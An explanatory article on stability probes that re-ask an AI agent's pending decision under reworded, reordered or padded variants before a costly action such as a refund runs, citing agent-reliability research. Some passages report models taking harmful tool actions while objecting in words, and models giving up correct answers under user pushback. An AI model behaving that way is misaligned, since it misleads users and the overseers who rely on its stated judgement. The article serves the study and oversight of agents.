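# Paraphrase and perturbation probes: testing whether an AI agent's decision is stable before it acts

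## What a stability probe does before an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it take actions, such as looking up an order, editing a file or moving money. A stability probe checks one of these actions before it happens. A program puts the agent's decision to the same model again, altered in ways that should not affect the answer, and compares the answers. If the model grants a refund under one wording and refuses it under another, the wording has influenced the decision, and somebody should probably look at the case before the money goes out.

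The method needs no access to the model's internals and no record of the right decision, so it is easy to set up, though every altered form requires another call to the model. Without a record of the right decision, the program can measure only whether the decision stays the same across the altered forms, not whether it is correct.

### The agent loop and the gap in it

Agents run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program combines the instructions, the user's request and everything that has happened so far into one text, the model's context, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments (for example, a refund tool with an order number and an amount). The program runs the tool, adds the result to the context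 and sends the context back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a reply to the user instead of a tool call request.

The model writes a request and ordinary code carries it out, so the model never touches the database itself. In Codex, each request to the model includes the whole history, so the server doesn't need to store earlier requests. A program can therefore save a copy of everything the agent had seen when it proposed an action, and query the model again from that point any number of times. This saved copy is the frozen state. The pending decision is the action the agent has proposed but the program has not yet carried out.

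Checking an agent's action before it runs matters because some actions are hard to undo. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists costly bookings, database changes and irreversible commands. Yet many agent loops execute a tool call as soon as the model proposes it, according to *Think Before You Act* (2026). That paper presents JevAct, a checking system that splits each step into four stages: propose, trigger, check, and commit or revise. Only calls that change a record and hand-offs that end the agent's attempt trigger a check.

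Developers can already run a stability probe in Anthropic's commercial kit for building agents, by putting it inside a function called a PreToolUse hook. The function receives the tool's name and arguments while the agent waits, and returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, ask (show the call to the user for approval) or defer (stop now and resume the call later). By default, the software blocks the call if the function runs past its time limit, normally 600 seconds. If the function crashes, the call goes on to the normal permission flow as though no check existed, unless the developer has chosen to block on failure. Blocking on failure is worth turning on, because a probe that makes a dozen model calls has more ways to crash than a two-line rule does.

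### One refund, asked four ways

Take an invented case. An online shop uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer writes that the espresso machine she bought for $1,840 leaks, and she attaches her receipt. The order record shows that the machine arrived 24 days ago. The shop's policy, which is part of the agent's context, grants refunds on faulty goods for 30 days after delivery to customers with a receipt. The agent proposes a call to the refund tool for the full amount. Before the call runs, the checking program turns the pending decision into a question with four options:

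> Order 7731, an espresso machine ($1,840), arrived 24 days ago. The customer reports a leak and has attached a receipt. The policy allows refunds on faulty goods within 30 days of delivery, with a receipt. What should the agent do next? (A) Refund the order. (B) Decline the refund. (C) Ask for a receipt. (D) Pass the case to a person.

Each altered form of this question is a variant. The probe makes three kinds of change.

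| Change | Variant of the refund question |
|---|---|
| Rewording | "A customer says the espresso machine in order 7731 leaks. She paid $1,840, received it 24 days ago and has sent her receipt. The shop refunds faulty goods up to 30 days after delivery if the customer has a receipt. Which step comes next?" The options stay as they were. |
| Reordering | The original text, with the options in a new order: (A) Pass the case to a person. (B) Ask for a receipt. (C) Decline the refund. (D) Refund the order. |
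| Irrelevant text | "The shop's warehouse moved to a larger building in the spring." The original question follows unchanged. |

A variant must be meaning-preserving, with the same correct answer as the original. This rule is easy to break by accident. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that replacing "write" with "discuss" in a coding request can switch a model from calling a tool to answering in text. The switch is reasonable, because the new verb changes the request.

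*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) gives usable rules for adding irrelevant text. The added sentence should stay within the broad topic, neither reveal the answer nor support or contradict it, and introduce something new, since restating the question tests very little. One example adds a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle to an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The warehouse sentence follows these rules, but "The customer has shopped here for nine years" would break them, because a human clerk might fairly take it into account.

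The program then compares the actions, not their letters, because "refund" has moved from A to D in the reordered variant. A variant whose answer differs from the pending decision is a flip, and the flip rate is the share of variants that flip. If the pending decision is "refund", and eight of ten variants return "refund" while two return "ask for a receipt", the flip rate is 0.2.

### What a flip shows, and two ways to be misled

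Wu and colleagues compare the procedure to cross-examination in court. A lawyer asks about the same fact several times from different angles, and a witness who saw the event should give the same account each time. Likewise, a model's answer should stay the same if it is well supported.

Every variant keeps the four things that bear on the refund the same: the fault, the delivery date, the receipt and the policy. If the model's answer depended only on those facts, it would be the same every time, so a flip means that something else changed it. That could be chance, since models usually pick their words with some randomness. It could also be an unlucky phrase, or position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label in a list. It is less certain that an answer changed by something irrelevant is probably wrong, because that inference relies on averages. Wu and colleagues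 found that it tends to hold across six sets of test questions, but in a single case an answer that flips can be right, and one that stays the same can be wrong.

A false alarm occurs when the probe flags a sound decision because the answers differ across variants. Suppose the model picks "refund" in six variants of an $1,840 case and "pass the case to a person" in four. The refund is correct, but passing a case of that amount to a person is also a cautious, defensible choice.

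A stable error is a wrong decision that stays the same across variants, so the probe passes it. Suppose the shop cut its refund period to 14 days last week, but the agent's context still contains the old policy. Every variant repeats the 30-day limit and every answer is "refund". The flip rate is zero, and the shop pays out money it does not owe. Another fifty variants built from the same context would not reveal this error, or expose a model that grants refunds to everybody. To catch such a model, the checker needs a contrast variant, in which a decisive fact has changed and the answer should change with it. For example, if the machine arrived 41 days ago, the model should decline the refund under either policy.

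In a hypothetical example, the program probes six decisions with ten variants each and holds back any decision that flips on three or more variants.

| Decision | Truth | Flips out of 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | passes |
| 2 | right | 0 | passes |
| 3 | right | 0 | passes |
| 4 | right | 5 | held: false alarm |
| 5 | wrong | 7 | held: error caught |
| 6 | wrong | 0 | passes: stable error |

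Researchers usually summarize such a table with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a score ranks a random correct decision above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the score is stability, so decisions with fewer flips rank higher. Four right decisions and two wrong ones make eight pairs. Each pair counts as 1 if the right decision ranks higher, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 if the wrong one ranks higher. Decision 5, which is wrong, ranks below all four right decisions, which adds 4. Decision 6, also wrong, ties with decisions 1, 2 and 3 and ranks above decision 4, which adds 1.5. The AUROC is 5.5 divided by 8, or about 0.69.

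The figure describes only ranking. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, separate ranking from calibration. If confidence scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A flip rate can rank decisions well and still be badly calibrated, so a rate of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance of error.

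### Two older versions of the idea

Software testers faced the same difficulty long before language models existed. They normally compare a program's output with the right answer, but often nobody knows the right answer. For such cases, *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking how a program's outputs relate to one another. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Confirming that a route is the shortest is impractical, but if every link runs both ways, swapping the start and destination should give the same distance. If the distances differ, the program has a fault. Matching distances don't prove the program correct, since it could be wrong by the same amount in both directions.

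Chen and colleagues intended the method for systems in live use as well as for testing before release, but required that test runs on a live system not modify its database. The same condition applies to agents. A probe that collects ten proposals to refund the espresso machine must not execute any of them.

Language models suit this kind of testing, but some of the violations it finds are spurious. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 expected relations, among them the rule that a paraphrased input should leave the output unchanged. The models broke the expected relation in 18% of tests on average, and in up to 80% for individual relations. The researchers checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine. In other cases the alteration had shifted the meaning, or two different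 outputs were both acceptable. These are old models, so the 18% is weak evidence about current ones. But the spurious violations come from the ambiguity of language, so if models improve while the tests stay as loose, spurious cases could well make up a larger share of the reported violations.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applied the method to agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The alterations included paraphrases, reordered constraints and distracting information. Gupta counted a run as successful if it left the system in the right final state, for example with a confirmed booking for the right passenger, regardless of what the agent wrote along the way. For agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% on the original tasks to 88.1% on the more heavily altered ones, though 20 tasks are too few to rely on the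 exact size of the drop. The rule of comparing outcomes is useful for a probe, which applies it to a single decision while the agent waits.

Psychologists have a similar check, called alternate-form reliability. They write two tests meant to measure the same thing at the same difficulty and see whether people score alike on both. The American Psychological Association's testing standards define the classical reliability coefficient as the correlation between scores on two such forms. Traub and Rowley (1991) give an example in which 199 eighth-grade students took two mathematics tests. Most students seem to have scored about the same on both, but one rose from 5 to 16 and another dropped from 27 to 16, so either score alone would have misled a teacher about those two students.

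When a person takes a test twice, the first test may affect the second through practice or boredom. *Reliability*, a chapter in the textbook Individual Psychometrics, addresses this with a thought experiment in which the examiner rewinds time before each test. Starting an agent from the same frozen state for each variant comes close to doing this, because no variant leaves a trace in the next. The chapter also warns that "Averaging does nothing to correct persistently wrong answers," which applies equally to models.

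### What other checks measure

Resampling looks most like a stability probe, but it repeats the identical question, so any differences in the answers come from the model's randomness alone. Wang and Zhang call this direct sampling and distinguish it from sampling with altered inputs. If a model favours whichever option comes first, and "refund" is listed first, it will choose "refund" in every repeat and look firm. Only moving "refund" to the bottom of the list exposes the habit. Resampling is still worth running next to a probe, since it shows how many of the flips would have happened without any change to the question.

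Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation than a probe, but Wang and Zhang point out that the stated figure may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows. Oh and colleagues tested stated confidence on simulated customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. Its AUROC for predicting success ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) later studied four models on runs of up to 50 steps in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Oh and colleagues also object to methods that compare repeated answers, which they consider too computationally demanding for long tasks. That is a fair objection to repeating every step of a run, but a probe repeats a single decision, and only when the decision is important enough.

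A second model can also review the action. JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act*, works partly this way. Before deployment, a language model turns the written policy into yes/no questions and code checks. When the agent proposes a change to a record, a separate model called Kev answers the questions with probabilities, and an answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. A flagged proposal goes back to the agent with an explanation. After two revisions, the next proposal goes through unchecked. On telecom troubleshooting tasks, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight agents, while results on airline tasks were mixed. The code checks and extra attempts also contributed to those gains, so the gains don't show the effect of the reviewing model alone.

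Unlike a probe, a reviewer compares the action with a written standard. The reviewer can therefore catch a mistake that the agent makes every time, provided the standard covers the mistake and the reviewer reads the case correctly.

Some checks don't need a model. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small programs that read the database and test a proposed change against a coded rule, such as whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. In the refund case, a program like that can check that 24 is less than 30, so there is no reason to use ten model calls for it. It is harder to write code that decides whether the leak she describes is a fault, or whether a blurry photo of a receipt belongs to this order. The shop depends on the model's judgement for those questions, and a probe can test whether that judgement is stable.

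## Choosing the decision and asking it again without steering the answer

An agent may make a dozen tool calls to settle one refund. Testing ten variants of each would take 120 extra model calls, mostly on steps where little can go wrong. The checking program therefore has to choose which decisions to test. When it asks the agent about a decision again, it must not hint at the agent's first answer.

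### Which decisions deserve a probe

A probe is worth running when the action is hard to undo, a mistake would be expensive, and a sensible person could choose differently. Looking up order 7731 meets none of these conditions, but refunding $1,840 meets all three. The shop may never get the money back, and a careful clerk might refund, ask for a photo of the leak, or pass the case to a manager.

The name of the tool doesn't always show whether an action is reversible. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios about when agents should check with their users, includes one where an agent clears generated files out of a Downloads folder. If the agent moves a thumbnail to the Trash, the user can restore it for 30 days, but if the agent deletes it permanently, the user can't get it back. One tool can do both, depending on a single argument, so the rule that triggers the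 probe has to depend on the arguments as well as the tool's name. In the shop, the rule might let a $15 refund through and trigger the probe for one of $1,840.

That rule belongs in ordinary code, because models differ a lot in how they react to the stakes. Pochampally wrote pairs of scenarios meant to differ only in how serious a mistake would be. When a mistake would be more serious, Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act 65 percentage points less often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did not change its rate of acting on any of the 12 pairs. The sizes of these effects are rough, since about half of the pairs on stakes and reversibility turned out to change something else as well.

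At many steps, an agent has only one plausible action. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured how a small open model, Qwen3-8B, distributed probability across 17 possible next actions in simulated retail customer service. Just after an order lookup, it put nearly all the probability on one action in 31 of 53 undisturbed cases. Asking the model to decide ten times at such a step would probably produce the same answer each time.

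Decisions that follow from a written rule are also poor candidates for probing. Three models that Pochampally tested on explicit rules scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. The agent's decision about whether a request meets the shop's 30-day limit therefore needs no probe, but its decision about whether the leak counts as a fault does.

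### Freezing the state

Xu and colleagues' experiment is a good model for the frozen state. They replayed each customer-service case up to a chosen point, keeping the policy, the customer's messages and all earlier tool calls and results identical. Then they changed one tool result and measured the next action, so any difference in that action came from the change. A stability probe works the same way, except that the change should not matter to the decision.

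The frozen state should include the system instructions, tool definitions, messages, tool results, and the model's version and settings. It should end just before the model started reasoning about the pending decision. If the saved text included "She has a receipt and is inside the window, so I'll refund her," every variant would start from that conclusion, and ten matching answers would all rest on the same piece of reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) makes this point about repeatedly questioning a single chain of reasoning. The answers share most of their history, so if that history is wrong, they are all wrong.

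Each variant then runs in its own copy of the frozen state, which contains none of the other variants or their answers. The program logs every tool call the agent returns but doesn't execute any that would change a record. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the copies must not write to them either.

Sometimes the agent stated its conclusion further back in the conversation. If it told the customer two messages ago that a refund was on its way, that message should stay in, because the shop has now made a promise and deleting the message would change the situation. The flip rate will probably be low, but part of that stability comes from the promise, and anyone reading the score should know that.

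### Taking the proposed action out

Models tend to stay with an answer they can see, so showing a model its proposed refund and asking whether it still agrees can steer it toward agreeing. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked the open model Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then asked again, with the first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and with advice from an invented second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer.

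When the researchers displayed a wrong answer as the model's own in a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, the model dropped it 74.5% of the time, so it was not simply copying. A visible answer therefore seems to have more influence when the right one isn't obvious, which is also when a probe is most needed.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an even stronger pull in a guessing game with ten numbered options. Once a randomly sampled choice was in the history, the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of branches. It is safer to delete the earlier proposal than to tell the model to disregard it, because the instruction may not be enough. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), a wrong draft left in the context could distort later answers to number puzzles even after the model had correctly judged the draft wrong, although one family of models was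 less affected.

Hints about the agent's choice can remain after the tool call is deleted. The question "The agent plans to refund order 7731. Is that right?" states the choice outright. A summary that calls the customer "eligible" also hints at it, as does an option list in which only the refund has an exact amount. The program should build its summary from the order record and the customer's messages, never from the agent's account of the case.

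### Listing the options or leaving the answer open

With a list, the program can read the answer directly. The list has to contain every action a competent clerk might seriously consider. If the shop also repairs machines but the list leaves repair out, a model that leans towards repair must pick something else. If it picks the same substitute every time, its answers will look stable because the best option was missing.

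An open question avoids this, but its answers are harder to sort. Pochampally asked for one or two sentences without showing any options, then had two other models sort the replies into decisions. The two models agreed on a definite decision for 1,095 of 1,440 replies, leaving about a quarter unresolved. A reasonable compromise is to ask the open question on a few dozen past cases, then list the actions that come up as the options.

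The program should use the same format for all variants of a decision. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 scenarios in five formats meant to be equivalent. Each model's largest change in how often it chose to act ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. For eight of the ten models, this change came from restating the options in the style of a policy. A probe that mixed formats would count such changes as flips, and nobody could tell them from flips caused by a reworded complaint.

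### Re-running the step or asking about it

The program can put the decision to the model again in two ways. In a re-run, it gives the model the frozen state with a small change, such as a reworded customer message, and lets the model choose its next action with its usual tools. In a separate question, it describes the case and asks what the agent should do, as in the four-option refund question.

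Asking a separate short question takes much less compute than re-running the agent on its full context. If that context has grown to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), ten re-runs would process 200,000 tokens of input, compared with about 2,000 for ten short questions. A server that stores its work on the shared beginning of a context can reduce the difference, but only for changes that come late in the text.

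A model's answer about an action can differ from what it does as an agent. Pochampally compared the two on the same 48 scenarios. In the first setting, models saw a proposed action and chose whether to act, ask permission, request information or refuse. In the second, they received the scenario as a task, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user. All ten models asked the user less often in the second setting.

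| Model | Asked the user when judging an action | Asked the user when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The acting models did not see the proposed action, built their own tool calls and read nothing about permission, so the experiment can't show which difference between the settings mattered. The list of options is one plausible cause, since an "ask" option reminds a model that it can ask.

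*Lumen-bench* (2026) similarly found that in 8.57% of 16,822 cases where models made substantive tool calls in a safety test, the model took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. The rate varied from about 1% for GPT-4.1 to 50% for Llama-4-Scout, and three newer models made no such calls. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) looked for a cause inside three open models. Interventions that reliably pushed a model's stated judgement towards "block" had much less effect on which action it preferred, so stated judgement and preferred action seem only loosely connected.

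In each model Pochampally tested, scenarios where the model more often chose to act when judging tended to be those where it more often called the proposed tool, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. That connection is strong enough to make a separate question useful as a quick first screen, but a re-run is the better test for the few decisions that matter most.

Either way, the program should first run the unaltered version in a fresh copy. Suppose the agent proposed a refund, but the plain four-option question already gets the answer "pass the case to a person". That answer differs from the agent's proposal before any wording has changed, so counting ten more like it as flips would mistake the difference for instability. A person may still want to look at the case. If this mismatch is common in past cases, the shop should switch to re-runs.

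During a re-run, the model may look something up before it decides. The program can supply the saved result and let the model continue until it proposes a change or replies to the customer. The scoring step determines whether two proposed calls amount to the same action.

### Why "are you sure?" is a poor probe

The easiest way to ask again is to add a message to the same conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the effects of such messages, separating the user's attitude (asking again, agreeing, objecting) from any answer the message contains. The open model Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation with different follow-ups.

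| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Objects, without offering another answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The model mostly adopted whatever answer the user stated, right or wrong. Simply objecting did far more harm than good. Asking again corrected none of the 81 errors the first time and only two by the fifth turn. Asking in a fresh chat also corrected none, which is less surprising because Tran had the model always pick its most likely next word, so an unchanged question had little chance of getting a new answer. Tran tested small open models on short factual questions, not agents' decisions.

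Objecting to a model's answer can improve its accuracy if the model has enough tokens to reconsider. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) responded to models' multiple-choice answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to reply, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

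Whether the challenge raises accuracy overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* the share of right answers abandoned, Lee gives the change in accuracy as (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, gaining 14.7 points and losing 9.0. With the same two rates, an agent that decides 95% of its refunds correctly would gain 2.2 points and lose 12.9. The rates vary with the questions. On an easier set, the same model would have benefited from the challenge at any initial accuracy below 93.2%.

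The larger problem for a probe is that nobody can interpret the result. *Certainty robustness* (2026) notes that a model which drops a correct answer after "Are you sure?" may just be deferring to the user's hint. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tried eleven challenges and found that more aggressive ones produced more agreement with the user. Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that, within the same conversation, a neutral repeat produces too few changes because the first answer is visible, while a challenge produces too many because models give opposing advice too much weight.

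A fresh copy removes both pressures, but it does not make the model a better judge. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a model review its own work for 150 planted errors. The model scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. The difference was not significant. A fresh copy is useful because a flip there can be traced to the alteration or to chance.

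### Letting the reasoning finish

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a probe can interrupt it. Mo and colleagues saved complete chains of reasoning on competition mathematics, cut them off at many points, and asked for the current answer at each point in two wordings. The two wordings produced the same answer 45% of the time near the start of the reasoning and 87% of the time near the end. Because the saved text was identical for both wordings, much of the early disagreement came from asking for an answer before the model had one.

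Early agreement can be just as misleading. On one problem, a model gave the answer 37 ten times in a row, then kept reasoning and reached the correct answer, 46. Across 1,500 of that model's reasoning chains, the first answer to appear three times in a row without signs of hesitation was correct 50.5% of the time, while the final answer was correct 90.7% of the time.

Two people also labelled 134 cases in which the repeated answers agreed and were wrong. In 56.7% the model had not yet converged on an answer, in 18.7% the agreed answer was an artifact of the probe's format, and the other 24.6% were settled errors. The cases come from one small model with a short token limit, which makes unfinished reasoning more common, so these percentages won't carry over to a shop's agent. They do suggest that some errors that look stable come from the way the question is asked.

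Something similar may be true of agents. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models in simple grid worlds and found that their preferences among actions became sharper around the point in their reasoning when they committed to one.

In the refund case, the program might ask too early, before the agent has read the order record, when "refund" is only a guess from the customer's tone. Or it might ask at the right moment but demand a single letter with no room to reason, and so compare a decision the agent reasoned about with ten that it didn't. Each variant should get the same reasoning settings as the agent had. If a variant hits its token limit before finishing, the program should run it again with a higher limit or record it as unanswered, not as a flip.

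### The procedure, in order

1. Let code pick the decision by its tool, arguments and cost, and settle whatever a written rule can settle. The $1,840 refund goes on to the probe once code has confirmed that day 24 is within the limit.
2. Hold the refund call and save everything the agent had seen before it began reasoning about this step.
3. Check the saved text for the proposed refund and for remarks that give it away. Remove them, unless they are facts of the case, such as a promise to the customer.
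4. Choose a re-run or a separate question. For a separate question, list every serious option and keep the format fixed.
5. Run the unaltered version in a fresh copy. If it does not return "refund", find out why before counting flips.
6. Run each variant in its own fresh copy, with the agent's usual reasoning settings and no power to move money.
7. Set unfinished answers aside and send the rest to be scored.

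## Rewording the question and adding irrelevant text

If a rewording changes the correct answer, a good model will change its answer too, and the probe will record a flip even though the model made no mistake. The hand-checked violations Terragni describes suggest this is common, so much of the work of building a probe is writing variants and discarding the ones that change the correct answer.

### Writing a rewording and checking it

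A language model can write the rewordings, but it should not be the model under test, which may misread its own text in the same way as the original. The choice of writer also affects the result. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared how often rewording and layout changes alter agents' answers, and tried three models as writers in eight test settings. Results with two writers from Alibaba's Qwen family correlated at 0.79, but results with the smaller Qwen writer and Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5-Pro correlated at only 0.34. Eight settings are too few to trust the exact figures, but using two writers from different companies is an easy precaution.

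For the espresso machine, the procedure could go like this:

1. List the facts that decide the case: the order number, the price, the 24 days, the 30-day limit, the reported leak, the attached receipt, and the fact that the policy *allows* refunds. Add what the question asks for, which is the agent's next step.
2. Ask the writing model for about fifteen rewordings if the probe needs ten. It must keep the listed facts, and should change the sentence structure and the ordinary words.
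3. Use code to confirm that every name, number and currency sign is still there and that no new ones have appeared.
4. Show both versions to a second model and ask it to list every difference in fact, condition or permission. Discard the rewording if any difference could affect the decision.
5. Discard near-copies of the original and of the other rewordings.
6. Have a person read a sample of what remains, or all of it when the decision is very costly.

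This rewording would pass:

> The buyer of an espresso machine (order 7731, $1,840) reports a leak and has attached her receipt. The machine was delivered 24 days ago. The policy allows refunds for faulty goods up to 30 days after delivery if there is a receipt. Which step should the agent take next?

Changing one phrase is enough to make it invalid.

| Changed phrase | Why the correct answer may change |
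|---|---|
| "says she has a receipt" | Nobody has seen the receipt, so asking for it becomes the right step. |
| "Delivery was about a month ago" | The machine may be past the 30-day limit. |
| "the policy guarantees a refund" | A permission has become a duty, so passing the case to a person looks like stalling. |
| "The espresso machine leaks" | The customer's claim has become an established fact. |

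Code would catch the second slip, because the number 24 is missing, but it would miss the other three, so the procedure needs a second model. Zhang and Guo used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They gave it the reference answer to each question, and it accepted a rewording if a correct solution would still reach that answer. A live refund has no reference answer, so it is better to ask the second model to list the differences between the two wordings than to ask whether the rewording is acceptable.

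Nearly identical rewordings make a decision look more stable than it is, because testing ten that differ only by a comma amounts to testing one ten times. One way to find them is to measure edit distance, which is roughly the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. In *AgentDiff*, it averaged 0.48 for full paraphrases, 0.26 for synonym swaps and 0.08 for formatting changes. A paraphrase that scores below 0.1 has therefore changed about as little as a text that was only reformatted.

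A model that rewords tasks can change them even when it is strictly instructed not to. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword agents' tasks and told it in capital letters to preserve all the information. In one published example, a traveller with three checked bags becomes one who will "have a few bags with me", three in total. This is vaguer, and an airline agent could reasonably ask whether they are carry-on bags. In another, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rewording mentions both France and Paris, which makes the task easier by saving the model two of its three steps. A person reading a sample of the rewordings would probably have noticed both changes.

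### One verb can change the request

The words that ask for the action need the most care. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, the source of the "write" and "discuss" example, used five verbs that ask for work, such as "add" and "build", and five that ask for analysis, such as "discuss" and "explore". The average probability that the open model Qwen3-8B would begin its response with a tool call was 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for analysis requests. These figures do not show how often changing the verb would switch the decision in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only pairs of requests in which it did.

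The researchers also looked inside the model for the cause. The text around a request, including the instructions and the template for writing tool calls, gives the model a strong tendency to call a tool. Analysis verbs activate internal features that suppress this tendency. When the researchers switched off five of these features without changing the wording, the model called the tool in 25.5% of the analysis requests, up from none.

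A probe that counted this switch as instability would penalise the model for reading the request correctly.

The same mistake is easy to make with a refund. "Refund the customer if the policy allows it" and "Review whether the policy allows a refund" look like paraphrases, but only the first is an instruction to move money. When the program rewords the customer's own message for a re-run, it must not change "I want my money back" to "I'd like to know about getting my money back", because a careful agent would answer the second message by explaining the policy.

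### Choosing irrelevant sentences

The program can use the same procedure for irrelevant sentences, with a different check. Wu and colleagues' rule is that an irrelevant sentence must have no bearing on the answer. To test this, the program can ask the second model, separately for each option, whether the sentence would give a sensible clerk any reason for or against that option. If the model answers yes for any option, the program should discard the sentence.

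"The shop sells this espresso machine in four colours" is irrelevant to the refund decision. "Several buyers of this machine have reported leaks" supports the refund, and "The shop has had a run of false claims this month" supports passing the case to a person. "She bought the machine as a wedding present" is less obviously relevant, but it might make a clerk wonder whether the money should go to the buyer or to the couple.

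Irrelevant sentences make a weak test if they are too obviously out of place. Zhang and Guo added an explicitly irrelevant sentence from a fixed pool, whatever the question was about. A model can probably ignore such a sentence more easily than one that fits the conversation, so their results may understate the effect of less obvious irrelevant text.

In a re-run, the added text fits best in the customer's message, because real customers include plenty of irrelevant detail, such as "Sorry about the typos, I'm on my phone." The written policy is a bad place for it. Shops don't usually put pointless sentences in their policies, so the model would have some reason to look for a meaning in one.

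### Why wording moves the answer

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. Two wordings of one question produce different numbers from the start, and nothing in this process guarantees that the differences will cancel out by the end. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, give an approximate limit on how far the result can move:

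> |log *p*₁ − log *p*₀| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

*p*₀ is the probability of a particular next token, such as the letter for "refund", after the original question, and *p*₁ is its probability after the rewording. The model's internal numbers at some layer are *h*₀ for the original and *h*₁ for the rewording, so the last term is the distance between them. The gradient *g* measures how steeply the log probability changes as those numbers change. The change in log probability is therefore at most the steepness multiplied by the distance.

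A rewording that changes a close decision may leave a firm one unchanged. In an invented example with a steepness of 0.02 and a distance of 10, the log probability can change by up to 0.2, which can lower a probability by about 18%. If the model gave "refund" a probability of 0.55, the rewording could lower it to 0.45 and let another option overtake it. If the probability was 0.99, it would stay above 0.8 and "refund" would still come first.

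Liu and Chu found that in an image classifier, the distance between pictures of the same kind of object mostly shrank through the early and middle layers, as the network grouped similar pictures together. In language models, the distance between differently worded versions of a question grew instead. In Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The steepness fell across the layers, but not by enough to stop the limit from rising. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording, so the distance seems to be a cause of that sensitivity.

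When the limit is high, a large change is possible but may not happen. The formula also assumes the model is roughly linear near the original question, and it covers only the next token, while an agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it acts. The eleven models in the experiments had at most about four billion parameters, and some date from 2019. The formula is a good explanation of why wording can matter, but it can't predict how often a current agent will change its decision.

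The experiments also measured how far different kinds of edits moved the internal numbers. Reordering words moved them further than swapping in synonyms. On open-ended instructions, typing errors had the largest effect, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing one to three words with equivalents. Typing errors probably have this effect because they break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. Adding them produces a realistic variant of a customer's message, but not of a question that a program wrote.

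In nine of the eleven models, the template (the fixed text around a question) accounted for more of the variation in the output than the question. A shop with thousands of refunds can therefore write a dozen templates with blanks for the order number, price, dates and complaint, and have a person check each template once. A program then fills in the blanks for each new case. This tests the part of the text with the most influence, and avoids the effort and risk of writing new rewordings while a customer waits.

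### Whether wording matters more than layout

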